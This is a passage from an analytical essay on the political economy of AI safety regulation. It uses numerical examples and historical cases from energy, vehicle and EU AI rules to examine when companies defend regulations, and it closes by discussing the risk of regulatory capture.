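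Suppose a safety rule is worth $100 million over five years to the companies that want it, and a $4 million campaign would raise its chance of survival by 20 percentage points. The campaign is then worth an expected $20 million to those companies. If there are four equal firms, each expects to gain $5 million, so any one of them would profit from paying for the whole campaign. If there are ten, each expects to gain only $2 million and would lose $2 million by paying alone. The ten firms may therefore not defend the rule, although sharing the cost would leave them with an expected joint profit of $16 million.

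Four firms can fail too, because each would rather receive $5 million for nothing than $1 million after paying the full $4 million. Suppose each decides without knowing what the others will do. A firm is indifferent between paying and waiting when it sees a 20 percent chance that one of the other three will pay, since 20 percent of $5 million is the $1 million it could have for certain. Each firm must then stay out with probability 0.8^(1/3), or about 0.93, so the chance that all four stay out is 0.93⁴, or roughly 74 percent. The main advantage of a small group is that four firms can agree to pay $1 million each and will notice if one doesn't. Ten firms would each owe only $400,000, but a firm that quietly dropped out would be harder to spot and easier for the others to do without. Olson thought that large groups got round this by offering members benefits outsiders couldn't get, such as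 legal advice or market data, and paying for the lobbying out of the dues.

Unequal firm sizes also help. If the largest of ten firms would receive 40 percent of the benefit, it would gain $8 million, enough to justify paying for the campaign by itself. The other nine would then get their share without paying.

The same reasoning applies to campaigns against a rule. If a rule costs four equal developers a total of $100 million over five years, a $4 million attack that cuts its chance of survival by 20 percentage points is worth $5 million to each of them, so any one of them would profit from funding it alone. If those 20 points were worth one dollar to each of 340 million Americans, the public's joint gain from keeping them would be 17 times the developers' joint gain from the attack, but no one would spend an afternoon defending the rule for a dollar. Concentration helps whichever side consists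 of a few large parties, and the firms that pay for a safety rule are always few.

### Owners, clients and changes of mind

Cloud providers own stakes in AI developers, which makes them less independent as defenders of rules on those developers. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic, according to court filings that year, and Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Later funding rounds have changed the percentages, but the ownership ties remain.

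In the earlier cloud example, provider P gained $12 million a year from a rule that shut out unchecked foreign rivals, which was just enough to justify a $10 million campaign. Suppose the same law also puts safety duties on developers, and P owns 27 percent of a careless developer, B. The duties cost B $18 million a year, and P's share of that loss is $4.9 million. P's stake in the law falls to $7.1 million a year, which makes the campaign worth only $7.1 million to P. That is less than the $10 million it would cost, so P doesn't campaign.

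An investor with shares in every developer has a reason to oppose a rule that the industry's most careful company would like to keep. For example, an investor with 10 percent of both A and B makes nothing from the customers who return to A, because the profit only moves from one of its holdings to the other. It still bears a tenth of the $13 million a year that the two companies spend on compliance.

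Auditors also depend on each developer's fees. If one auditor had all five clients from the earlier audit example, it would take in $15 million a year and spend $12 million, mostly on staff. If one client left, the auditor would take in $12 million and make no profit until it cut staff. Such a firm would be reckless to testify for a duty that one of the five is trying to remove, even if the duty is good for its business. Being larger only partly reduces this dependence. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, well under 1 percent of its worldwide revenue, but its Houston office relied heavily on that one client.

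A single company's change of mind can also settle a dispute. If two developers favour a bill and two oppose it, one switch makes the split three to one. In an evenly divided industry of 200 firms, one switch would make it only 101 to 99. OpenAI's recent moves have had this kind of weight. Besides asking for SB 53 to be strengthened, it asked Congress in September 2026 for testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and checks that a model must pass before release, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. It has also endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Trade associations cannot easily claim that audits are unworkable when one of the largest companies that would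 undergo them is asking for them. But a law that passed because one company changed its position is vulnerable if that company reverses itself.

### Whether safety rules shut out small firms

Critics of AI regulation often argue that large firms want it because small ones can't afford to comply. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers lack expertise and turn to the companies they mean to regulate, which produces "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats". The closed negotiations over Illinois's SB 315, in which OpenAI and Anthropic took part, are at least consistent with this argument.

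The thresholds in the state laws are the usual reply. Training a model with 10^26 operations, the point at which the laws begin to apply, is expensive. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

which costs about $140 million. To a company that can spend that on one model, $1 million a year for filings and legal review is a small matter. The heavier duties also wait for the $500 million revenue threshold, which counts the revenue of affiliated companies.

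The computing threshold will cover smaller firms over time if legislatures don't change it. If the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year, the same run will cost about $24 million in five years. The revenue threshold would still protect a start-up from most of the burden.

Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, cannot withdraw a model after release or see what people do with it. They therefore objected strongly to SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for preventing severe harm. The current state laws require them to publish documents and report incidents, which they can do. But California's act counts the computing used for later modifications towards its 10^26-operation threshold, so a small company that adapts somebody else's very large open model may be unsure whether it has become a frontier developer.

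Investors in start-ups have found it easier to organise than the start-ups have. Suppose a $4 million campaign against regulation would be worth $500,000 to each of a hundred small AI companies. No single company would pay for it, but an investment firm that owned a tenth of every one of them would gain $5 million and would pay. This may partly explain why Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many young AI companies, has been so active in opposing regulation.

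The best evidence on regulation and market concentration comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside technology suppliers they used for services such as advertising and measurement. In the first week, the websites' use of suppliers fell by 15 percent. They tended to drop small suppliers and keep large ones, particularly those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

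Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a more lasting effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019 and concluded that the regulation drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. Many of the apps that left had few users. But some apps become popular unexpectedly, so fewer new apps probably meant fewer successful ones too.

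The data regulation applied to nearly every firm that handled personal data, however small, so these results are a poor guide to a law with a $500 million threshold. But the websites were choosing suppliers that looked safe, rather than complying on their suppliers' behalf, and that behavior may carry over. A business that buys AI services might prefer a developer with an audit report, which a small developer exempt from the audit wouldn't have. California's voluntary verifiers could help small developers if their prices are low enough.

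The exemption answers the complaint about moats, but it also gives careful developers less reason to defend the rule, because the rule doesn't raise an exempt rival's costs. If *s* is the fraction of the customers A hopes to win back who are with competitors above the threshold, A's stake in the earlier example becomes 6*s* − 1 million dollars a year. When half of them use exempt firms, the stake is only $2 million. Over five years, a $4 million campaign that buys 20 points is worth one year's stake to A, so A would pay for it alone only if *s* were above five sixths. Legislators would struggle to fix this by lowering the threshold, because that would burden small firms, the opponents voters find most sympathetic.

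### What the companies spent in 2026

Companies and their executives spent money on the congressional elections of November 2026 to influence AI regulation. They spent most of it through *super PACs*, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants a light national rule that displaces state laws. A rival, Public First, wants stricter safeguards and a larger role for the states.

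| | Leading the Future | Groups seeking stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on primaries | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
| Spent on general elections, to 20 October | About $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Total by the broader count after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (Public First's own figure) |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 (Public First) |

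The first two rows are CNBC's count from official filings, as reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The others are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). The totals differ widely, perhaps because the broader count includes state races and other spending, but the groups seeking stricter rules are ahead in both. The win rates mean little because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

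Much of the money went to one Democratic House primary, in which Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against him and a Public First affiliate spent about $15 million for him. He lost with 35 percent of the vote to the winner's 39. After that, both networks mostly withdrew from close races. Sledge calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general elections. The observers he interviewed think the companies had realised how unpopular AI had become.

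Companies took different sides. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit behind the Public First committees, on condition that the money does not go towards electing candidates (Anthropic (2026)). The condition has limited effect, because a group with more money for public education can direct more of its other donations to elections. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). About a quarter of the money for the stricter side thus came from one developer. This roughly fits Olson's account of a large member paying for everyone else, and the others would have to replace Anthropic's money if it lost interest.

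Meta, by contrast, put $65 million into four of its own super PACs, aimed at state elections. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* links the spending to the company's concern about a patchwork of state AI rules. Anastasakos (2026), citing a New York Times report, writes in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* that the committees had returned $25 million to Meta by August. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and declined to explain them.

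OpenAI was divided internally. Its president, Greg Brockman, gave Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but dropped the second gift after the Bores race because of pressure from employees. Inc. (2026) cites an analysis finding that people who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates who had written state AI laws. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that Brockman acted in a personal capacity and that no outside group speaks for the company. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes how separate the company was from the group, reporting that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief political strategist, advised on creating it.

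The cost of complying with existing state laws is too small to explain these sums. Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments, while a developer with a safety programme might pay $1 million a year to comply with a law like SB 53. Leading the Future's donors were probably more worried about laws that states might pass next. The money didn't always buy agreement. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

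Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. He meant this as a warning to advocates of new rules, but the threshold also protects existing state laws. A federal bill to preempt them would need the same 60 votes, so people who want to keep them only have to block it, which is much easier than passing a bill.

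### Four similar firms, or four different ones

The split among developers helps a rule that needs defenders. Suppose a market has four firms of equal size. Some are careful, with A's yearly cost of $1 million, and the others are careless, with B's yearly cost of $12 million. Each careless firm loses customers worth $6 million a year, and the careful firms share them equally. If every firm is careless, no customers move. The example leaves out the one-off cost of building a safety programme.

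| Market | Yearly stake of each careful firm (millions of dollars) | Yearly stake of each careless firm (millions of dollars) | Firms that would pay alone for a $4 million campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four careful | −1 | none in the market | None |
| Three careful, one careless | +1 | −18 | One, against the rule |
| Two careful, two careless | +5 | −18 | Two for, two against |
| One careful, three careless | +17 | −18 | One for, three against |
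| Four careless | none in the market | −12 | Four, against |

In a market of four firms, a rule has corporate defenders only when one or two of the firms are careful. If all four are careful, they would slightly prefer to avoid the paperwork, but none would pay to attack the rule, so it may last without defenders. The worst mixed market for the rule has three careful firms and one careless one. The careful firms gain so little from the rule that they wouldn't fund a campaign to defend it even together, while the careless firm has a strong reason to attack it.

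In this example, the careful firms always have less at stake than the careless ones. When two firms are careful and two are careless, the campaign is worth a combined $10 million to the careful firms and $36 million to the careless ones. The careful firms therefore need help from outside the industry, or a legislature that is already reluctant to repeal.

The differences may also shrink while the rule is in force. A careless firm that has run a safety programme for several years may keep it after repeal, because its staff, customers and insurers have come to expect it. Customers would then have no reason to leave the careful firms, and each careful firm's stake would fall from $5 million a year to minus $1 million. The careless firms would also lose most of their reason to attack the rule, because they would no longer want to cut much of the spending it requires.

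## When regulated firms have defended their rules

Companies rarely publish what a rule is worth to them, but they often have to take sides when a government moves to weaken one. The fullest record of this comes from American energy rules, because successive administrations have reversed several of them more than once in ten years.

### Mercury from power plants

In 2012 the EPA limited mercury and other toxic emissions from coal- and oil-fired power plants. Much of the industry objected, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the agency should have considered costs before deciding to regulate. By then most plants were close to complying. The agency weighed the costs in 2016 and kept the limits, and in 2018 the Trump administration announced that it would reconsider that decision.

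The power companies then changed sides. In July 2018 the main associations of investor-owned, public and cooperative utilities, two trade unions and the Clean Energy Group (2018) asked the EPA to leave the underlying Mercury and Air Toxics Standards "in place and effective". They estimated that plant owners had spent more than $18 billion on compliance, and every covered plant had already met the limits. American Electric Power and Duke Energy wanted the rule kept because they could not recoup what they had spent, according to Bloomberg Law's *We Already Spent the Money, Keep Air Toxics Rule* (2018).

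The associations also gave a better reason to keep the rule than the money already spent, which is not in itself a stake. In many states a public commission decides which costs a utility may pass on to its customers, and in 2018 many commissions were still reviewing the cost of the mercury controls. A commission might refuse to let a utility charge customers for equipment that the law no longer required.

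Suppose a utility has installed $500 million of controls, and repeal would create a 10 percent chance that its commission refuses to let it recover the cost from customers. Repeal then carries an expected loss of $50 million. Running the controls costs $10 million a year, but customers pay for that, so the utility would save nothing by switching them off. A company that sold power at market prices would save $10 million a year from repeal and put no revenue at risk. Price regulation gives the utility a stake in keeping the rule because repeal could stop it from recovering money it has already spent. AI developers have no commission that gives them a similar stake.

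The EPA partly granted the request. In 2020 it withdrew its finding that the regulation was "appropriate and necessary", which was the rule's legal basis, but left the limits in force. A coal company, Westmoreland, then sued to overturn the limits themselves. In April 2022 most of the same associations supported restoring the finding because the industry had fully complied, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Revocation of the 2020 Reconsideration* (2022). The EPA restored it in 2023, and the Edison Electric Institute thanked the agency in *EEI Commends EPA for Restoring the Appropriate and Necessary Determination for MATS* (2023). The companies' letters may not have saved the limits, because when the EPA left them in force it relied on a 2008 federal appeals court ruling that it could not simply take power plants off its list of regulated sources.

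The same industry opposed the next version of the rule. In 2024 the Biden administration cut the limit on particles from coal plants by two thirds and required plants to monitor them continuously. The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association, which had signed both letters, asked the Trump administration to review the new limits and filed comments in favour of repealing them. In *EPA Repeals Mercury Rule That Threatened Critical Electric Co-op Generation*, Christian reports for the association that it celebrated the EPA's repeal in February 2026. The repeal restored the 2012 limits, according to the American Public Power Association. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) estimates that the repeal will save $670 million, less than 4 percent of what the industry had spent on the original rule. The cooperatives had defended the original rule after paying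 to comply with it, but opposed a far cheaper one they had not yet paid for.

Calpine, Exelon and Public Service Enterprise Group had defended the original rule for a different reason. They supported the EPA in court from 2012, three years before the first deadline. They generated most of their power from gas and nuclear plants, or had already fitted controls, so the limits mainly raised their competitors' costs.

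### California's car standards

The Clean Air Act lets California set its own vehicle standards if the EPA grants a waiver, and other states can adopt them. More than 30 percent of the American car market follows California's rules, according to Michigan Public (2025).

In 2019 the Trump administration moved to revoke California's waiver and relax federal standards. Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California that July to cut their new cars' emissions by 3.7 percent a year nationwide. The Obama administration's standards had required cuts of roughly 5 percent a year, and the Trump administration later adopted 1.5 percent. In October General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration in court.

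These companies made similar products for the same market, and all of them had spent heavily on cleaner engines. They disagreed mainly about what would replace the existing standards. Ford and its partners feared years of litigation and a country divided between two sets of rules. They preferred a milder agreement with California to the chance of a weak national standard that the next president might reverse. The agreement led the Justice Department to open an antitrust inquiry into the four companies, which it dropped within six months.

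Less than three weeks after Joe Biden won the 2020 election, General Motors stopped backing the Trump administration in the lawsuit over California's waiver to set its own vehicle emissions standards. Its factories and compliance costs had not changed since the vote, but the rules likely to come next had. Toyota and others followed early in 2021, and the EPA restored the waiver in 2022.

In 2025 the carmakers' association opposed a newer California rule. Claims Journal's *Major Automakers Want Congress to Bar California 2035 Electric Vehicle Plan* (2025) reports that the rule required 35 percent of the model-year 2026 cars each company sold in the state to be zero-emission, rising to 68 percent by 2030. In *Congressional Repeal of U.S. Gas Vehicle Bans* (2025), the Alliance for Automotive Innovation told House leaders that electric vehicles made up only 10 percent of new sales nationally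 in 2024, and warned that companies might have to ship fewer petrol cars to meet the quota. Under a 35 percent quota, a company that sold 100 cars in a state, 10 of them electric, could sell only 28 in total if it found no more buyers for electric ones, so its petrol sales would fall from 90 to 18. Credits and the rule's allowance for plug-in hybrids would have softened this, but the quota rose every year.

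Carmakers had spent billions on electric models by then. That spending didn't make them defend the quota, because they still had to find buyers and many were losing money on each electric car. CBT News' *Automakers and dealers urge Congress to block California's ACC II mandate* lists Ford and Volkswagen, which had both sided with California in 2019, as members of the association that was asking Congress to overrule the state. However, an association's letter does not show what each member wanted.

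The carmakers' association had asked Congress to cancel one waiver "and only that waiver". In May 2025 the Senate voted to cancel three, two of which covered trucks and other heavy vehicles, according to Hogan Lovells' *Senate effectively blocks California's EV mandate and related waivers*. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent agency rules by simple majority, although the Government Accountability Office had advised that the act did not apply to a waiver. The main defenders were states, eleven of which sued on the day the resolutions became law, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025).

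By September the association also wanted weaker federal limits on tailpipe emissions for 2027 to 2032, according to Bloomberg Government's *Carmakers Urge Limits on Emissions Rules Forcing EV Sales* (2025). Tesla, which makes only electric cars, asked the EPA to keep the federal rules. It earned about $2.8 billion in 2024 by selling regulatory credits to carmakers that would otherwise have missed their targets in America and abroad.

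### Methane leaks

Oil and gas companies split by size rather than by technology over limits on methane, the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas. The EPA limited leaks from new wells in 2016, and the Trump administration proposed dropping the limits in 2019. BP, Shell and ExxonMobil urged the administration to keep regulating methane. The Independent Petroleum Association of America, which represents smaller producers, supported the rollback.

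Inspecting a well costs about the same whether it produces a lot of oil or a little. If inspections cost $2,000 a year for each well, they add about half a cent a barrel at a well that produces 1,000 barrels a day and $1.10 a barrel at one that produces five. The large companies also sell natural gas as a cleaner fuel than coal, a claim that any producer's leaks can discredit. Three companies could not protect that claim by acting voluntarily, so they had a stake in a rule that covered every producer.

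Oil companies that had defended federal methane limits lost in August 2020, when the EPA dropped the limits. In June 2021 a Democratic Congress restored them, using the same Congressional Review Act that Republicans later used against California. BP and Shell supported the restoration, but almost all Republicans voted against it. The companies made much the same arguments in both years, and the change of majority did more to bring the limits back than anything the companies did.

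They did not support every methane rule. In 2022 Congress created a charge on large facilities' excess leaks, starting at $900 a ton. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, opposed the charge, although it had accepted direct limits the year before. In 2025 Congress cancelled the EPA's rule for collecting the charge and postponed the charge until 2034.

### The clean-energy tax credits

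The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 came closer than any of these rules to paying people to defend it. It gave tax credits to wind and solar projects, battery factories and buyers of electric cars. By most counts, about three quarters of the factory investment that followed was in congressional districts held by Republicans, none of whom had voted for the act. Supporters hoped the investment would protect it.

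In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter in favour of keeping the energy credits. Nearly all of them voted for the budget law of July 2025, which cut the credits back sharply. To qualify, wind and solar projects had to begin construction within a year or be running by the end of 2027. The credit of up to $7,500 for buying an electric car ended that September. Credits for battery factories, nuclear power and geothermal energy continued into the 2030s, though with new restrictions.

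The clean-energy tax credits had large, easily traced benefits, the kind that the history of Social Security suggests people will defend. But the law that cut the credits also extended the 2017 tax cuts, so a Republican who wanted to save a factory at home had to vote against the party's main achievement of the year. Defending the credits therefore took far more than a lobbying campaign. Ending them also saved roughly half a trillion dollars over ten years, which the law's authors needed. And many of the factories had only been announced, so they had no workers yet to write to their representatives.

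The defenders had some success. The House version would have given wind and solar projects only 60 days to begin construction, and senators extended this to a year, which was enough time to be useful to a company with a site and permits. But the credits that lasted longest went to technologies Republicans already liked, so their survival is weak evidence that the recipients' lobbying worked.

### Colorado's AI Act

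Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 to prevent discrimination when companies use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, rather than to address catastrophic risk. It never took effect. Governor Jared Polis asked for changes when he signed it, and in a special session in August 2025 legislators postponed its start to 30 June 2026.

In April 2026 xAI sued, and the Justice Department intervened on its side. According to LexBlog, a federal magistrate judge stopped the state from enforcing the act on 27 April, after Colorado's attorney general agreed to the pause because a rewrite was coming. No judge had decided whether the act was lawful. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the replacement requires notices, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools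 materially influence an important decision, and it takes effect in January 2027 unless xAI's suit delays it. The new law omits the bias audits that the first act required, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026).

Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the new law as the result of several years of negotiation between consumer protection advocates and people worried about costs to business. No company appears to have argued for keeping the original law. Firms that would have sold the bias audits had no Colorado revenue to lose, and firms that had begun to prepare could reuse some of their paperwork under the new law.

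Governor Polis had supported the ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, while Attorney General Phil Weiser was one of 40 attorneys general who opposed it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Colorado had a law but no office, fees or enforcement record that would have given officials more to defend. The lawsuits may have determined when the legislature acted, but Polis had already wanted a rewrite for two years when they were filed.

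### Europe's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest product duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are programs that sort job applications or assess loans. Others are built into products such as machinery and medical devices. The duties were due to take effect in August 2026 for the first group and August 2027 for the second.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause, while privacy and consumer groups opposed any delay, as Euronews (2025) reported. A European Commission spokesman said "there is no pause", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Commission proposed a pause that November, and the EU adopted it in July 2026, moving the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

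The technical standards that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act were late. Many member states had also missed an August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would approve conformity assessment bodies, the private organisations that check products before sale. Hanane Taidi, who runs those organisations' trade association, told Armangau (2025), in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, that the system could not fully work until the authorities existed. Her members therefore could not have earned money from the duties on the original date, even if the law had kept it.

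Industry groups used the gap to press for delay. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), the technology association DIGITALEUROPE asked the EU to adopt the postponement separately and quickly, and to argue about the content of the Act later. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) repeated the request in March and cited the EU's new sustainability-reporting rules as a precedent. The EU had proposed delaying those rules in February 2025, and Parliament had dealt with the delay by early April. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller firms, also hosts a *Joint Letter* asking for a delay until six months after the standards and guidance are ready, and until at least August 2027.

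Consumer groups objected most strongly. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, described the November proposal as deregulation that almost exclusively benefited large technology companies. No firm that had prepared for August 2026 seems to have campaigned to keep that date, and the certifiers didn't either. SGS, one of the largest testing companies, told clients they had "more time to prepare" (*EU AI Act “Omnibus” Update*, 2026).

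The certifiers did oppose a push by some politicians and companies to move AI in products out of the Act and into the separate laws for each type of product. In March 2026 the association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies and its competitor DEKRA signed an open letter with AlgorithmWatch, The Future Society and other research and advocacy groups. The signatories argued that most existing laws on products such as toys and radio equipment contained no AI requirements, and that nobody could guarantee when new ones would appear (TÜV-Verband, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung*, 2026). In April the association called for swift implementation along the lines of the Commission's proposal, which already contained the later dates (Kloepfel Consulting, *Implement AI Act swiftly*, 2026).

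The certifiers' financial interests explain the choice well. Suppose a certifier expects to earn 5 million euros a year in profit from checking the AI in these products. A year's delay would cost it 5 million at most, and perhaps nothing if no authority could have approved the certifier in time. Losing the products would cost it 25 million over five years. The certifiers mostly kept the scope they wanted. The final compromise made special arrangements for machinery, and Bitkom, the German digital industry association, complained that it made none for medical devices and radio equipment.

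The European companies had also wanted to pause the duties on general-purpose AI models, but those duties began on time in August 2025, and the 2026 postponement left them in place. They avoided delay mainly because the Commission's AI Office already existed to supervise the models and a code of practice was ready before the duties began, and defenders of the duties had little to do with it.

### Whether a rule needs to have started

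Colorado postponed its act and the EU postponed its high-risk duties before anyone had to comply, and no regulated company fought for either. This fits the idea that a rule postponed before it starts creates no sunk costs and therefore no defenders. If so, each postponement would make the next one easier by preventing the spending that might have led companies to resist it.

But several rules have won defenders before they took effect. Calpine and Exelon defended the mercury limits in 2012 because the limits would burden their competitors. The carmakers' agreement with California covered model years that had not begun, since a company must design a car years before selling it. The TÜV companies defended a market that did not yet exist. In January 2025 Unilever, Nestlé, Mars and several other companies urged the EU not to reopen its sustainability rules, some of which did not apply yet. The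 companies had already invested in preparing and expected to do better than less prepared competitors, but the EU postponed most of the rules.

Sunk costs can give a company a stake in keeping a rule, and a company can also gain one before it incurs those costs, through expected income, an advantage over rivals or long planning. But a company that expects only costs from a rule, and has not yet paid them, will welcome a delay.

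Weak support can also be the cause of a delay rather than its result. Colorado's governor already disliked his state's act when he signed it, and the companies that wanted Europe's duties postponed had wanted lighter duties from the start. Neither case shows how many firms would have defended these rules after three years of compliance.

OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 after the Hugging Face breach, when the act was already in force. Nobody in Sacramento was trying to repeal it at the time, so OpenAI was not defending it against an attack.

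### What the defenders had in common

The table rates each case from the point of view of the companies named. "Costs paid" means they had already paid much of the cost, and "worse alternative" means they expected the rule's likely replacement to leave them worse off. A dash means the rule placed no duty on them or their rivals.

| Companies and rule | Costs paid | Worse alternative | Gain traced to rule | Rivals covered | Able to organise | Low partisan heat | Recent incident | What they did |
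|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities, 2012 mercury limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Defended them |
| Cooperatives, 2024 mercury limits | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Sought repeal |
| Ford, Honda, BMW, Volkswagen, California standards, 2019 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Defended a milder version |
| Carmakers' association, California electric quota, 2025 | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Sought repeal |
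| Large oil companies, methane limits | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Defended them |
| Recipients of clean-energy credits | Partly | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | No | No | Defended them, saved some |
| Companies facing Colorado's AI Act | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Stayed silent or sought changes |
| Companies facing the EU's high-risk duties | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Sought delay |
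| Certifiers, the EU's high-risk duties | Partly | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Partly | No | Defended scope, not date |
| OpenAI, SB 53 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Sought extension |

Wherever companies supported a rule, two conditions held at least in part: the companies faced a worse alternative, and they had a gain traceable to the rule. Neither condition held where companies attacked a rule or stayed silent. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two conditions together come close to defining a stake, and because a company's gain is easier to identify once the company has written a letter defending it.

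Paid costs are a less reliable guide. Counting "partly" as yes, they match the companies' behaviour in eight cases out of ten, and the exceptions are the carmakers of 2025 and the European companies that wanted a delay. But a match that good can easily arise by luck, because if all seven columns were filled in by coin toss, the chance that at least one would match eight or more cases is about one in three.

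Every group in the table could organise, so the ability to organise doesn't distinguish those that defended their rules from those that didn't. The table leaves out people who had interests in these rules but no trade association, such as job applicants rejected by software in Colorado and families living near coal plants. Whether a rule covered rivals doesn't distinguish the cases either, although that coverage was probably essential for the methane companies and for Calpine.

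Partisan conflict did not stop companies from defending a rule, but it strongly affected whether they succeeded. The utilities kept their mercury limits and the certifiers kept most of the scope of the EU's rules in disputes that few voters followed. The Trump administration dropped the methane limits, a Democratic Congress restored them, and a Republican Congress later cut back most of the clean-energy credits. A frontier AI rule that became a party issue would probably fare more like the credits. The table has only one recent incident, which is too few to separate the effect of the Hugging Face attack from that of costs OpenAI was already paying.

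These cases are also a poor sample. Most are famous because companies did something surprising, such as asking to be regulated, while rules that nobody attacks rarely make the news. Several involve the same administration and the same few trade associations, so the ten cases are not independent. Public letters leave out what a company told legislators in private.

A fairer test would take a full list of rules that came under attack and rate the conditions before looking at what companies did. Researchers could start with the 16 agency rules that Congress cancelled under the Congressional Review Act in 2017 and 2018. They would also have to include the rules that Congress considered cancelling but kept, because a successfully defended rule would not be among the 16. In May 2017, for example, the Senate voted 51 to 49 against taking up a resolution to cancel a separate rule on methane leaks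 from public land.

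## The risk of defending the wrong rule

The utilities that defended the mercury limits wanted to recover the price of their equipment from customers. The equipment worked, but they would have had the same reason to defend the rule if it hadn't. This points to the main objection to building a constituency for an AI safety rule:

1. A firm pays to keep a rule only if the rule leaves it better off than the likely replacement would.
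2. What leaves a firm better off need not make AI any safer.
3. Drafters who want firms to defend a rule will therefore choose terms that firms value and drop terms that firms dislike.
4. The rules that last will tend to be weak ones, and some will last because they are weak.

A firm can gain from a useless rule. Illinois's SB 3444, for example, offered developers a liability shield for little more than following a document they wrote themselves. Drafters may be able to avoid weak rules by attaching the benefit to the strict part of a rule, and a careful developer gains more from a strict rule than from a lax one.

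The careful developer may still not campaign to replace a lax rule with a strict one. In the earlier example, compared with no rule, a strict rule left careful developer A 5 million dollars a year better off and careless developer B 18 million worse off. A lax rule that B could satisfy with a vague framework gained A nothing and cost B 3 million. Suppose the lax rule is in force and a legislature considers the strict one. Keeping the lax rule saves B 15 million a year, or 75 million over five years, so the 10-million campaign from the earlier examples is worth 15 million to B. The same campaign for the strict rule is worth only 5 million to A. B therefore pays to defend the lax rule, even though it would have preferred no rule, while A doesn't campaign because doing so would cost more than it is worth.

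### Capture

The economist George Stigler gave the argument its classic form in 1971. He argued that industries can get subsidies, barriers to new competitors, curbs on substitutes and fixed prices from politicians in exchange for votes and money. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes his conclusion that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In one of his tests, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, and tighter where railways carried freight over short distances and had the most business to lose to trucks.

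The industries Stigler described wanted strict rules for others. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) report in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that people who follow AI policy mostly fear that industry will win weak rules instead. The paper defines capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This excludes bad laws that industry did not influence and good laws that it asked for.

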